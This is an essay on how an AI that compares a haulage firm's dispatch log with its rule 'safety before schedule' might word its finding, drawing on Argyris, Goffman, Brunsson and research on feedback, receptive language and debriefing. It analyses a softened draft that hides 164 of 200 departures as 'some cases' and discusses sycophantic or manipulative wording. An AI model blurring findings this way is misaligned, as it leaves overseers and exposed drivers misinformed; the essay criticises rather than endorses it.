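Self-affirmation means reminding people of something else they value before they meet a threat. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and don't need to succeed at everything. If the director has just been thinking about something that matters to her and she does well, one bad finding threatens her less, so she can consider it. The reminder should concern a different value from the one in question. Praising her devotion to safety just before the figures on fatigue warnings would make the contradiction more painful.

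Receptive language shows that the writer has considered the other side's view and accepts that their own could be wrong. The writer acknowledges a reason the reader might give, says where the two agree, and hedges their claims. A reader who sees her objection already acknowledged has less need to defend it, and hedged claims let her change her mind without feeling defeated. The Model II report included "I think" and "I could be wrong" because they were accurate, but here they are also meant to put the reader at ease.

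Blaming the system is common advice in medicine. In *There's No Such Thing as “Nonjudgmental” Debriefing*, Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2006) brought advocacy-inquiry into medical simulation. They ask instructors to assume that a mistake made sense to the person who made it. In their example, an anaesthetist delays treating a patient who is running short of oxygen while he looks for a bag-mask (a hand-operated breathing device), because he believes he can't help without one. They add that a nurse who expects punishment for reporting an error will report at a very different rate from one who expects the report to improve the work. Similarly, if dispatchers feel accused, they may record less in next quarter's log, leaving the AI with less to find.

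Telling the responsible person privately first removes the audience, so the director can correct a mistake or get used to the news before her colleagues see it. Similarly, Rudolph and colleagues leave an instructor's serious concerns about a trainee's judgment or motives for a conversation after the debriefing. But the six consultants' performance didn't change, even though their managers met each of them separately, for as long and as often as the consultant asked.

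### The haulier's report, softened

With all these devices in use, the report to the director might read:

> Thank you for the chance to look at the first quarter's dispatches. The team has kept customers supplied, and it showed its care by holding back 36 lorries after a fatigue warning. Dispatchers work under pressure, and contracts with late penalties can make their decisions harder. In some cases, the current arrangements may not give them as much room to act on a warning as they would like. There could well be good reasons for this that aren't in the log. It might be worth looking at the process together at some point. I have raised this only with you, so you can decide whether to take it further.

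The director would probably rather receive this note than either of the earlier reports. It blames nobody, and she can agree to look at the process without admitting anything. But she could also read it without realizing that anything was wrong. It describes 164 departures out of 200 as "some cases", and it leaves out both the gap between 95% and 62.5% and the AI's judgment that practice departed from "safety before schedule". Because nobody else has the note, the matter ends if she doesn't reply.

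The soft version also contains more guesswork than it seems to. The log records that 36 lorries left late after a warning, but not that dispatchers held them back because of it. The lorries may have been waiting for a forklift. The compliment is therefore as untested as the claim that "dispatchers ignore warnings". The sympathetic remark about penalties is also untested, because it treats the contracts as a cause of the pattern when replacement drivers or mild warnings might explain it. Readers seldom ask for the evidence behind a compliment, so the AI has to check it unprompted. Blaming "the current arrangements" also hides the fact that some manager presumably agreed to those penalty clauses.

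### Argyris's objection

Argyris would have called the soft version Model I, because the AI has reached a judgment, kept it private, tried to prevent bad feelings and controlled what the director learns. The label would still apply if the AI did this kindly, because he thought people who follow Model I regard avoiding a confrontation as caring and thoughtful.

In the strategy+business interview, his cautious manager tells himself, "I'll go around China first so that I don't make him too defensive." When the employee is guarded, the manager takes it as proof that he was right. But he can't know whether the criticism or his indirectness caused the guardedness, because he never gives the criticism directly. An AI could make this mistake on a larger scale. If directors responded warily to its softened reports, its developers might decide that the reports should be even softer.

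The chief executive who wrote down his private thoughts beside a script had the same trouble. To be "diplomatic", he pretended that his four department heads agreed about a problem when they didn't. He meant to reassure them, but they grew wary and tried to work out what he was really getting at. They had been hiding things from him too, to avoid upsetting anyone. When they discussed his script, all of them were quite willing to talk about what they had been avoiding. Readers of a written note can't hear a tone of voice that would reveal what the AI is holding back, but a director may still wonder why she has received a page of compliments and a suggestion to look at "the process".

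Rudolph and colleagues discovered the problem in their own teaching. Instructors at their simulation centre at first withheld judgment and asked leading questions. They told trainees that mistakes were there to learn from, then noticed that they themselves tended to cover mistakes up. In Argyris's terms, their theory-in-use contradicted their espoused theory. Their opinions showed in their expressions and tone, trainees became confused or suspicious, and the careful neutrality suggested that mistakes were shameful.

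They compare three ways an instructor could speak to Damon, the anaesthetist. If she says she can't believe it took him 90 seconds to notice the falling oxygen, she may humiliate him, but he will know what she thinks. If she asks only what the patient's oxygen level was when he went to look for the bag-mask, he has to guess what she thinks. They recommend that she tell him she saw him step away as the patient got worse, that she thought there might have been other ways to give oxygen, and that she would like to know how he saw it. The four of them had led about 2,000 debriefings this way, but they don't report a comparison with the older method.

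Many clinicians believe a debriefer should be neutral. For *"A debriefer must be neutral" and other debriefing myths*, Seelandt, Walker and Kolbe (2021) interviewed 37 clinicians, researchers and administrators about debriefing after real clinical events. When asked what a debriefer should never do, interviewees most often said judge or take sides. Only three wanted the debriefer to share a point of view, and one of them complained about a debriefer who had plainly noticed something but wouldn't say it directly. Mistakes were the most commonly named taboo subject. Seelandt and colleagues argue that a debriefer who offers no view can make an issue undiscussable. Their interviews can't show that neutrality has this effect, and when asked what stops people from exploring mistakes in detail, interviewees mostly named repercussions instead.

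All of this is evidence against tact that hides a judgment, but much weaker evidence against a courteous report that states one. Argyris said that he had nothing against morale, and that leaders who pursue valid knowledge in a "unilateral and defeating" way will produce less of that knowledge. But his evidence suggests that lowering the threat isn't enough. The manager who brought in a trusted outsider and spent three hours admitting his own mistakes had followed nearly all of the second view's advice, and his team still blamed the client. When he wondered why they hadn't raised these complaints during the project, one of them said that they hadn't wanted to alienate the client.

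### Where tact becomes concealment

A hint is the clearest case of concealment. Goffman called hints deniable communication. By the usual rules, the sender may not act as if he had officially conveyed the message, and the recipient has the right and the obligation to act as if she hadn't officially received it. A hint is no use in a discrepancy report, because good manners would then require the director to do nothing. Anyone who hints follows much the same rule as one that Argyris drew up to explain the angry consultants' behaviour, which was to disguise the implications of a conclusion and deny them if anybody pointed them out.

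The philosopher Sam Berstler defends hints, arguing that speaking transparently is not always the most effective course. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, she gives the example of an employee, Linda, who looks pointedly at a colleague, Brad, and tells a meeting that she knows nobody there would ever leak information. Several people know that Brad did. Linda could later say she was speaking generally, and she would get away with it even though nobody would believe her. In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler explains this by social norms that forbid others to retaliate against the speaker, however obvious her meaning. She thinks such norms contain conflict, because Brad is rebuked but not publicly shamed and so has less reason to escalate the conflict.

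She may be right about Linda, but the AI's position is different. Linda's hint works because her colleagues already know about the leak. The director may not know about the 164 lorries, and a hint can't convey the figures. Deniability also mainly protects the speaker, and the AI has no career at the haulage firm to protect.

Berstler is much less tolerant of open secrets, which stop a group from acting on what its members know. In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, she adds that the rule against mentioning an open secret is itself an open secret, which is close to what Argyris meant by undiscussability. In MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem*, she allows that colleagues who keep quiet about someone's eccentric but harmless habit may simply be gracious, but other open secrets protect powerful people who have done serious wrong. If the depot's messages reveal that a dispatcher sings over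 the radio at night, the AI can leave that out, but it must report that drivers may be tired.

Tact, then, may change the tone of a report, the order of its parts and who reads it first, as long as the reader ends up knowing the same things. To check a draft, the AI can ask whether someone who read it once could say what happened, how often, and which stated value it contradicts. The soft version fails. This one passes, and it is still considerate:

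> This note compares lorry departures after fatigue warnings with the rule "safety before schedule". Dispatchers can have little time to decide. On one trip, the warning came at 05:42 for a 06:00 departure. In the first quarter, 164 of 200 lorries left on time after a warning. That was 114 of 120 with a late penalty and 50 of 80 without one. I think practice went against the rule, and did so more often when lateness cost money. The log does not record who drove, who decided or how severe the warnings were, so I could be wrong on either point. The attached sheets list the dispatches and the results that would change my mind. You are getting this note a week before dispatch so that you can correct any errors. Dispatch will get it on 23 April either way, and Ms Shaw will take replies until 30 April.

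This version takes its acknowledgement from the log, ties its hedge to named gaps in the records, and assigns no blame for a decision that the AI can't trace. The director has the finding to herself for a week, with a fixed end date, so she can correct it but not suppress it. This version drops the warm opening, and a defender of tact could fairly object that she will still find it painful to read.

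A company could reduce some of the discomfort of criticism before the AI delivers it. Rudolph, Raemer and Simon, three of the educators who gave up neutral debriefing, also recommend lowering the threat before a simulation exercise starts. *Establishing a Safe Container for Learning in Simulation* (2014) argues that a good briefing makes people feel safe enough to discuss their mistakes frankly, though it offers this as promising practice in a field without agreed theory or evidence. Before the AI reads anything, a company could similarly decide which records the AI will compare with which values and who will see a finding first, and agree that nobody will be disciplined on the basis of the AI's report alone. The AI could then word its report fairly plainly.

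### When wording becomes manipulation

The considerate version still contains wording that the AI chose partly for its effect on the director. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether the wording eases her fear of humiliation, which helps her judge the finding, or weakens her habit of checking what people tell her, which bypasses her judgment. The AI may not know which it has done. Self-affirmation is a worrying case because a director who feels secure might weigh a sound finding more fairly, but might also accept a false one without checking it. If 39 replacement drivers turn up in the tachograph records, the finding will have been false and the company will have needed her to doubt it.

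Goffman knew that people exploit one another's tact. He described street salesmen who put on an act that will collapse unless the customer buys, so the customer buys to spare them embarrassment. An AI that made a great show of humility might win the director's agreement in the same way.

The test for gimmicks is useful here too: would the wording still work if the director knew the reason for it?

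| Device | A reason the AI could give the director | A reason that would spoil the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "I mentioned the 18 minutes because they make the decision harder." | "I praised your team so that you would go easier on my figures." |
| Hedging | "I wrote 'I think' because the log does not show who drove." | "I wrote 'some cases' so that you wouldn't ask how many." |
| Blaming no one | "I named nobody because I can't tell who decided." | "I blamed the contracts so that you would find it easier to agree." |
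| Telling her first | "You have a week to correct my mistakes." | "I told only you, so that nobody else would ask about it." |

The AI needn't include these reasons in the report, where they would be tiresome, but it should be ready to give them if she asks. It may be wrong about its own reasons, particularly if training has made it sycophantic (inclined to please people at the expense of accuracy), so the test works better when a second person applies it to the draft.

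The last row shows a gap in the test. The director might be happy to hear that the AI told only her so that nobody else would ask. Tact tends to favour senior people like her. Goffman quotes an eminent civil servant's cynical remark that nobody need consider a junior clerk's feelings when removing him from his post, whereas a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation". The drivers have more to lose from a vague report than she has from a clear one. The AI should therefore be able to give them its reasons too, and it would struggle to explain to a driver who had set off at six in the morning after a fatigue warning why it wrote "some cases".

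## Third view: wording cannot protect a finding that threatens interests

The haulage company's director might read the considerate version of the report, check the dispatch numbers, agree with every one and still do nothing. Holding lorries back after a fatigue warning could mean paying late penalties, keeping spare drivers on call or losing customers to a less careful haulier. On the third view, she has understood the report and decided, without reasoning badly, that acting on it costs too much.

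The first two views rest on the assumption that the main obstacle is how the reader reacts to the finding. If the obstacle is that change would threaten people's interests, better wording may only lead them to consider the report for longer before someone suppresses it.

### Gaps that serve a purpose

Some gaps between word and practice are useful to the people in charge. Brunsson (1986) argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* that organizations need support from outsiders with conflicting demands. Powerful outsiders may want a company to make high profits, provide many jobs and pollute little. The company can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it decides and a third with what it does. Later writers call this organized hypocrisy.

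His example is a Swedish city that had money for only one of the many investments its voters wanted. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The following year's budget left it out and included four other projects, of which the city carried out one, a new Town Hall. In less than a year, the city had supported many projects without carrying out most of them.

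An organization can contradict its stated values without anyone in it being a hypocrite. At the haulier, a safety team may have written "safety before schedule", while a sales team signed contracts with late penalties and the dispatchers got the lorries out. The company tells insurers and drivers the rule and still gets customers their deliveries. A report that compares the rule with the log may therefore describe an arrangement that has benefited the leaders who read it.

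Sociologists use the term decoupling for this separation of formal rules from daily work. Organizations maintain it partly by keeping inspections light and goals vague, and by trusting that colleagues act in good faith. In one local government that Brunsson studied, some politicians supported decisions in the city's executive and then voted against the same decisions in the public council, because they thought the council was there to display conflict. An AI that compared the two sets of minutes would find a contradiction, but the politicians could reply that they had been doing two different jobs. An AI with access to all the files can easily make the comparisons that a decoupled organization avoids, so it may be unwelcome however it words the result.

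An organization's actions can also counteract its ambitious official talk and so compensate for it, which *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* calls reverse coupling. If the haulier answered the report with a stricter promise about rest, dispatchers might make up the lost time elsewhere, and the report would have widened the gap between what the haulier says and what it does.

Brunsson's evidence applies better to a city than to a haulier. He studied Swedish municipalities, which have to answer to everybody, and he thought that companies could often find a niche where the demands on them agree. A gap may also be useful without anyone keeping it for that reason. The city could afford only one project, so most of the list would have gone unfunded whatever the politicians intended. Hypocrisy also stops being useful when outsiders insist that practice match the promise. Penklis, in *Bridging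 the gap between talk and action in organisational culture*, warns company directors that such gaps give an organization "space to manoeuvre" but can look to society like greed or lies.

### Silence and power

Many findings of this kind never become reports. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account, traces it to top managers' fears and unspoken beliefs. Top managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, because it seems less accurate and more threatening to their power when it comes from below. They may ignore it or attack the credibility of whoever brought it. Many also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers create few channels for bad news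 and then mistake the silence for consensus. In a company like this, perhaps nobody will ask the AI to compare the rule with the log.

Morrison and Milliken only partly support the third view, however. A manager who avoids feedback for fear of feeling incompetent is much like the managers Argyris described, and gentler wording might help him.

Other critics think Argyris misunderstood what an organization is. The overview *Chris Argyris* questions his assumption that people learn best where they keep political behaviour to a minimum. An organization may instead be a coalition of interest groups whose goals emerge from bargaining. If so, the people at the haulier may never have shared its stated value. The drivers' union may have won the sentence about safety, and the sales team the penalty clauses. The discrepancy would then be a compromise between them, and a report that exposed it would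 help one side, however neutral its wording.

In *Unrecognized Defenses of Scholars*, Argyris also accused leading scholars of decision-making in firms, mainly James March, of reasoning defensively about gaps in their theory. But he agreed with them that limited learning and partly resolved conflicts often dominate organizational life.

*Improving Executive Group Decision Making With a Focus on Undiscussables* (Donovan, 2014) reviews the complaint that Argyris neglected power. Brookfield objected that business teams use the ladder of inference to avoid brand images that would upset customers, which raises profits and leaves capitalism unchallenged. Bokeno defended Argyris for offering criticism that people could act on, and doubted that the critics' own explanations had ever liberated anyone. Donovan, who facilitates meetings of senior executives, concludes that Argyris left the link between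 power and undiscussable subjects largely unexplored.

To explore it, he uses the political theorist Steven Lukes's three dimensions of power. The first and most visible is winning an open dispute, as when the director overrules a dispatcher who wants to hold a lorry. The second is keeping a dispute from starting, for instance if fatigue never gets onto the agenda of the weekly meeting. In the third, people come to want what suits the powerful, so drivers might think that driving tired is part of the job.

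An AI's report can put fatigue on the agenda if somebody circulates it. The third dimension is harder to detect from records, because contented people don't complain. An AI should also hesitate to claim it has found this dimension. Donovan recounts that Stewart Clegg, another theorist of power, objected that nobody can determine objectively what somebody else's real interests are.

Self-interest and defensive reasoning can be hard to tell apart. Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational learning II*, describe a chief information officer who told his staff that line managers found them uncooperative and expensive. The staff answered that the line managers didn't know what they wanted and that there was no sense in planning. He privately thought they were acting like babies, but he kept the conversation on plans. Argyris and Schön interpreted this as Model I behavior on both sides. But the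 staff also had their budget and workload to defend, and line managers could have used any admission of fault against them. The company eventually fired the information officer and put a "tough line officer" in charge, so the danger was real.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the costs without retraining anyone. If the haulier's largest customer dropped its penalty clause and the director then took up a finding she had shelved, cost was probably the obstacle.

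### A two-stage illustration

This illustration uses invented figures in arbitrary units. Leaders decide in two stages. They allow discussion of a finding if the embarrassment would be less of a burden to them than suppression. They then act on the finding if the change would be less of a burden than suppression. The burden of suppression is 60, because somebody has to withdraw the report, colleagues may notice and the story may get out.

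If a blunt report causes 80 units of embarrassment, the leaders suppress it at once, without considering how much the change would harm their interests. Good framing cuts the embarrassment to 20, so they discuss the finding. They act on it if the change would do 50 units of harm, but if it would do 100, they suppress the finding later, perhaps by giving it to a working group that soon stops meeting.

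In this example, framing determines whether the leaders act if the change costs less than 60. If it costs more, they bury the finding either way, and framing affects only how soon. The claim that framing merely delays suppression is therefore true only of the more expensive changes. Even then, the delay may help, because more people learn of the finding and can raise it again if the costs change.

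An AI can sometimes also help reduce the cost of change. If most of the penalty loads in the log belong to two customers, the company might need to renegotiate only two contracts, at a cost of 40 instead of 100. Reporting that fact could help more than any choice of tone.

The illustration makes good framing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that leaders don't look ahead. Leaders who do will add the embarrassment to the cost of the change. Even the cheap change then costs 70, compared with 60 for suppression, so they bury the well-framed report immediately. They would act only if the AI brought the embarrassment below 10 or something raised the cost of suppression.

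### Precise evidence and legal exposure

Precise written evidence makes a finding riskier to suppress. The director can shelve a finding worded as "some departures may merit a closer look" with little risk. If she shelves a list of 164 dispatches and a tired driver later has an accident, people will ask who read the list and when.

Argyris hoped for something similar from information technology. In the strategy+business interview, he said that more chief executives had lost interest in hiding things because they knew people could now get at the information. He was arguing that organizations could become more open, but his explanation depends on concealment becoming harder, as someone who holds the third view would expect.

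The same list also creates legal exposure because it records that the company knew about the warnings, and a court may judge a company more harshly if it knew of a danger. Leaders who anticipate this have a reason to prevent such reports by restricting the AI's access to the log or forbidding it to compare the log with company rules. Suppose the loss from doing so is 80, mostly in useful summaries. The loss from embarrassment is still 20, and the loss from making the change is still 50.

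| Report (all well framed) | Act on it | Suppress it | Prevent such reports | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 70 | 60 | 80 | Suppress |
| Precise | 70 | 110 | 80 | Act |
| Precise, with legal exposure | 100 | 140 | 80 | Prevent |

Precision raises the cost of suppression by 50, which is enough to make the leaders act. Legal exposure then adds 30 to the cost of both acting and suppressing, because the list documents the first quarter's departures whatever the company does next. In the last row, the leaders would have made the change, and they prevent the reports only because of what the reports would prove about the past. This is awkward for Argyris's approach, because the checkable evidence he wanted gives the leaders a reason to stop the AI from looking.

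Preventing the comparison may cost the company more than 80 in practice. An injured driver's lawyer could still count the departures in the log herself, and an order forbidding the comparison might look worse in court than the comparison would. The AI can limit the company's exposure a little by reporting what the log shows and leaving words like "negligent" to lawyers, but it shouldn't blur the figures to protect the company.

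### Argyris's replies

Argyris's first reply was that fear of reprisal is often an untested assumption. Donovan describes a workshop that supports this. A team member had privately concluded that her manager closed down a discussion because he was controlling and afraid of a heated argument. When the manager shared his unspoken thoughts, the team learned he had believed one person was taking over the meeting with an issue that mattered only to her. He was surprised and disappointed to hear how they had seen him. Morrison and Milliken also accept that employees can exaggerate the danger, as when somebody disagrees with management, then misses a promotion, and coworkers gossip that the first led to the second.

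One of Argyris's own examples is less clear. A chief executive realized that some of his senior managers had kept solutions to themselves because they expected him to condemn them. He told them he did not intend to, and asked them to speak up if they ever saw him "clobbering" someone for saying what they believed, but added that he might still do it. The managers may therefore have predicted his behaviour quite well, even though they had misjudged his intentions.

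People who give this reply accept that testing the assumption can do harm. Argyris said that if a boss invites disagreement and then gets angry, the subordinate will not be candid again. Argyris and Schön also granted that people's reluctance to confront an organization's defensive habits makes sense "in the world as it is", although they thought this reluctance helped keep that world in place. An AI has less to lose from testing the assumption because nobody can demote it, but a dispatcher whose message it quotes is still at risk. The reply also doesn't help with a director who fears nobody and has simply weighed the consequences.

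Argyris's second reply was that change must begin with senior managers. Defensive senior managers, he wrote, tend to disown new ways of reasoning that come from below, which may seem strange or even dangerous to them. He therefore started at the top and moved to the next layer only after tape recordings showed that the senior managers behaved differently under difficult conditions.

In the same interview, he had said that "power is not an issue here", because superior and subordinate both need the skill of questioning each other's reasoning. In his second reply, he concedes that power greatly affects whether anyone can use that skill. If senior managers can disown a new way of reasoning, they can also disown a finding, and an AI's report will usually reach them before any training does. He also doesn't explain why they would want the training. In the interview's main example, the chief executive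 wanted it himself. He was considering dismissing one of the people at the table as part of his strategy, and the group discussed with him how to handle that conversation. He still had the power to dismiss somebody even though they could all question his reasoning.

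## Does wording change how people take criticism?

The first two views both predict that people will respond differently to the same criticism if it is worded differently, and researchers can test this. The response could be a change in feeling, belief or practice. The haulier's director might feel less attacked, she might accept that practice departed from "safety before schedule", or the company might start keeping lorries in the yard after a fatigue warning. She could also like the softly worded note without learning anything from it, or accept every figure without changing how the company operates.

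### Feedback and performance

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi reviewed decades of research on feedback interventions, which they defined as giving people some information about how well they had performed a task. They combined 607 effect sizes covering 23,663 observations. According to CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, these came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants.

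On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations (d = 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

For the average effect to be 0.41 and a third of the effects to be negative, the effects must vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about 0.95, more than twice the average. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither sampling error nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain the harmful cases. The second finding counts against the view that criticism fails simply because it is unpleasant.

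Their explanation was that feedback can turn people's attention to the details of a task, to their effort, or to themselves, and it seemed to help less the closer attention came to the self. On this account, "management puts money before safety" is poor feedback because the director will start thinking about what sort of manager she is, whereas a list of dispatch numbers keeps her attention on the lorries. The compliment in the soft version may have the same fault, because telling her that the team "showed its care" also invites her to think about what sort of people they are.

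In *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter account of this work, Kluger and DeNisi called feedback a double-edged sword. They measured performance, though, so we can't tell from their figures whether people felt attacked or agreed with the feedback. Learning one's score on a task is also less painful than learning that one's company breaks its own safety rule.

### Receptive language

The best evidence that wording affects how people regard the writer comes from research on disagreement. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to recognize receptive language and studied government executives discussing contentious policies. People thought more highly of executives as teammates, advisers and workplace representatives when the algorithm and the executives' partners rated them as receptive. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't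 predict this, which shows that people are poor judges of how open they sound, much as Argyris claimed. A writer who wants to know whether a report sounds open should therefore ask somebody else.

Yeomans and colleagues also found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts during arguments drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This doesn't prove that the wording prevented attacks, because patient people may both write gentler posts and avoid the worst quarrels. In another study, the researchers gave writers a "recipe" for receptive language. Readers rated messages from writers who followed it as more persuasive and preferred those writers as future collaborators.

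However, someone can rate a report as persuasive without changing their own mind. The director could call it very persuasive and mean that it would persuade someone else.

Researchers came closer to measuring persuasion in a study of conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. They trained some participants in receptive language and told others to be as persuasive as they could. The two groups were equally persuasive, but people who talked to the receptive group were more interested in hearing their views on other subjects. Receptive language apparently made people more willing to talk to the speakers again, which matters for an AI that will deliver another summary next quarter. But the study gives little reason to expect the director to accept this quarter's finding.

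The training also worked partly through what people expected of each other. Participants who had taken it and learned that the other person had too became 50% more willing to discuss vaccines. Rewording the report would not set such expectations, but a company could try to set them by telling managers in advance how the AI will report a discrepancy and how it will treat their replies.

*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* defends this focus on language on the grounds that words are easy to observe and count, and that changing what people say may be a more practical way to improve a disagreement than changing their inner states. Argyris's warning about gimmicks still applies, because a speaker can sound receptive for an hour without intending to reconsider, and the vaccine conversations don't rule that out.

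### Affirming a value and recalling a failure

Self-affirmation experiments usually ask people to write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them before they read an unwelcome message, such as a warning about one of their habits. *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* (Epton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of such experiments on health messages. People who had affirmed a value accepted the message slightly more than those who hadn't (d = 0.17). The effect on intentions was similar (d = 0.14), and the effect on later behaviour was larger (d = 0.32).

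An effect of 0.17 means that the typical affirmed reader accepted the message more than about 57% of unaffirmed readers did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Different experiments measured different outcomes, so the three figures don't follow the same people from reading to acting. That may be why behaviour changed more than acceptance did.

These results give the second view some support. They don't settle the worry about manipulation, because health warnings are normally true and the experiments can't show whether affirmed people would also be readier to accept a false one. The participants had also written about their own values. A sentence of praise from an AI would be a much weaker form of affirmation, and the director might wonder why the AI had included it.

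Experiments on hypocrisy more closely resemble a discrepancy report. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*, Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) had students record a speech urging younger people to use condoms. Some also had to recall occasions when they had failed to use one themselves. Afterwards, the students had a chance to buy condoms. Of those who had both made the speech and recalled their failures, 83% bought them, compared with half or fewer in each of the other groups.

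So people can respond to a gap between their words and their conduct by changing their conduct, at least for one purchase. But these students had stated the value in their own words and recalled their own failures, and nobody had accused them of anything. The director would be reading about failures that an AI had found, alongside a rule that she may not have written.

An AI could imitate the experiment by asking her to pick ten dispatches with a fatigue warning and look up what happened next. That might work better than any paragraph it could write. But if the AI had already counted all 200 and hadn't told her the result, it would be easing in. It would have to tell her the total first and then suggest that she check some cases herself, which would probably take away some of the force of discovering the gap on her own.

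### Questions that only look like inquiry

Model II requires writers to want answers to the questions they ask. In *Genuine inquiry*, Le Fevre, Robinson and Sinnema (2015) examined how often people do this when they have a concern about somebody's work. They define genuine inquiry as inquiry that comes from an open mind and a wish to learn. Pseudo-inquiry can use the same words, but the speaker may be making a point in the form of a question, or collecting easy agreements that will make it hard for the other person to object later.

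The blog post *Are you a genuine inquirer?* (2015) describes the method. Thirteen school leaders, all volunteers from a graduate programme in educational leadership, each talked through the same scenario for about eight minutes with an actor playing a teacher. A week later, the leaders received transcripts and wrote down what they had thought or felt at each point but not said. Argyris had used a similar exercise with the chief executive who set his private thoughts beside a script.

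One leader made no inquiry. Two made only pseudo-inquiries, and the other ten mixed a little genuine inquiry with a lot of pseudo-inquiry. The researchers had expected to need a category for conversations in which the inquiry was genuine, but none fit. Le Fevre and colleagues attributed this to judgmental thinking, a tendency to avoid negative emotion and a wish to stay in control of the conversation. These are close to the governing values of Model I.

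The leaders differed from Argyris's description in one respect. They knew they weren't good at genuine inquiry and said so when they assessed themselves, whereas the executives in his X and Y exercise were astonished to hear this about themselves. Perhaps the graduate programme had taught the leaders to notice this weakness, but they still had it.

Thirteen people in one simulated setting are too few to establish how common genuine inquiry is. The researchers also sorted the thoughts using categories from the theory they were examining, though they used new participants and a standard scenario. *Are you a genuine inquirer?* reports their suspicion that leaders would do worse in real life, since people usually perform better in scenarios.

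*The Quality of Leaders' Problem-Solving Conversations* (Robinson, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examines three leaders' conversations about real problems at their schools. The leaders seldom said what they thought had caused the problem, and they seldom tested beliefs that might upset the other person. They agreed on solutions that didn't match the causes they privately believed in. The study did not test the researchers' theory of what better conversations would achieve.

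In a larger set of real conversations, 43 school leaders in New Zealand held 331 important beliefs about their problems but didn't tell the other person 181 of them (55%). Ten minutes was too short to discuss everything, but the leaders were especially unlikely to disclose their beliefs about causes, and they left more than 80% of their explanations for the problem untested. They also gave reasons for their own beliefs about seven times as often as they asked for the other person's reasons.

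When they did test a belief in some way, they mostly stated it or gave a reason for it. Only 37 of 329 such remarks (11%) explored a disagreement, examined whether a solution fitted the cause, or checked that the two people really agreed. In one conversation, a leader told a teacher that she wasn't displaying the aims of her lessons, and that the children therefore didn't understand them. The teacher answered that the aims were all in her modelling books and offered to show them. She also thought the children knew the purpose of what they were learning. The leader didn't take up either point, and both people went on assuming they were right.

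The teacher's offer is the kind of reply a Model II report is meant to prompt. If the director replies that all the replacement drivers are in the tachograph records and the AI keeps discussing penalties, its invitation was pseudo-inquiry, however openly it was worded.

Experience may not help people much in checking their own assumptions. Robinson and colleagues describe a two-year study by Mintrop and Zumpe of nine expert school leaders on a doctoral programme. Instructors and coaches prompted the leaders to gather data and check their assumptions, but the leaders mostly looked for confirmation. A director invited to refute a finding could easily be just as selective and search the log for dispatches that went well.

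### Training the person who criticizes

Viviane Robinson, an educational researcher at the University of Auckland, has spent much of her career turning Argyris's ideas into training for school leaders. In the Schools Week article *What makes leaders most effective in improving student outcomes?*, Robinson describes leaders who feel they have to choose between solving a problem and keeping a good relationship. Most protect the relationship by playing down the concern, asking leading questions or putting the conversation off. Others are blunt and risk a grievance. In her programme, which the Ambition Institute has piloted in Britain, participants work on problems from their own jobs and examine the thinking behind what they said.

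One evaluation measured the effects on pupils' reading. In *Conversations that Make a Difference to Student Learning*, Patuawa (2025) explains that she chose the subject because too many school interventions brought change without improvement. She reasoned that the teaching of reading would improve if middle leaders, who are responsible for other teachers' work, got better at solving problems together with those teachers. In *Addressing Inequity and Underachievement*, Patuawa, Sinnema and colleagues (2023) tested this with pupils who had not yet reached the standard for their age, using interviews, transcripts of conversations and reading results. The leaders' conversations improved significantly, and so did the pupils' reading.

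This is the most encouraging result for Model II, because it includes what happened after the conversation. The training was also only for the leaders raising the problem, not for the teachers hearing about it. Argyris had insisted on training senior managers first, which left it doubtful whether Model II could work on an untrained reader. Patuawa and colleagues give some reason to think it can.

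Better conversations may not have caused the pupils' progress. Schools often give extra attention to children who are behind in reading, and some of these children catch up anyway. The leaders also gained a theory, practice and a reason to keep talking about particular pupils, so nobody can say how much their choice of words contributed. Robinson writes that the improved collaboration "resulted in" faster progress, but she is judging her own method.

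### Debriefing after simulated emergencies

Medical educators have had about twenty years to test advocacy-inquiry. *What is simulation-based medical education (SBME) debriefing in prehospital medicine?* (Ahmad, Page and Goodsman, 2023) illustrates how it differs from ordinary tact. A trainee has treated a wheezing patient with magnesium instead of salbutamol, the usual first choice. In a "feedback sandwich", the instructor praises the quick assessment, mentions the drug and finishes with more praise. With advocacy-inquiry, the instructor says what he saw, says that salbutamol usually comes first, and asks why the trainee chose magnesium.

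Ahmad observed nine hours of a course run by London's Air Ambulance, then interviewed four instructors and three participants. One participant had been through a debriefing in which nobody asked why the team had made its decisions, and called it "really unfulfilling". This supports the first view's emphasis on asking for reasons. The same participant said that people who couldn't release their emotions after a hard scenario left frustrated and worried, which limited what they learned. That is closer to the second view. An interview with one person can make both ideas plausible, but it can't show which matters more.

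Fey, Roussin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Teaching, coaching, or debriefing With Good Judgment* that asking trainees to explain their reasoning isn't always appropriate. Instructors who worry about seeming harsh sometimes resort to "hinting and hoping" with beginners who need to know what to do. If a trainee is pressing on a patient's teeth while inserting a breathing tube, the instructor should say so, explain that a tooth could break and show the trainee how to lift the instrument. Asking for reasoning makes sense when the trainee has enough experience to have a reason for the choice.

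By that standard, an AI should ask the haulier's dispatchers what happened between the warning and the departure, because they know and the AI doesn't. It doesn't need to ask a new clerk why he entered the departure times in the wrong column.

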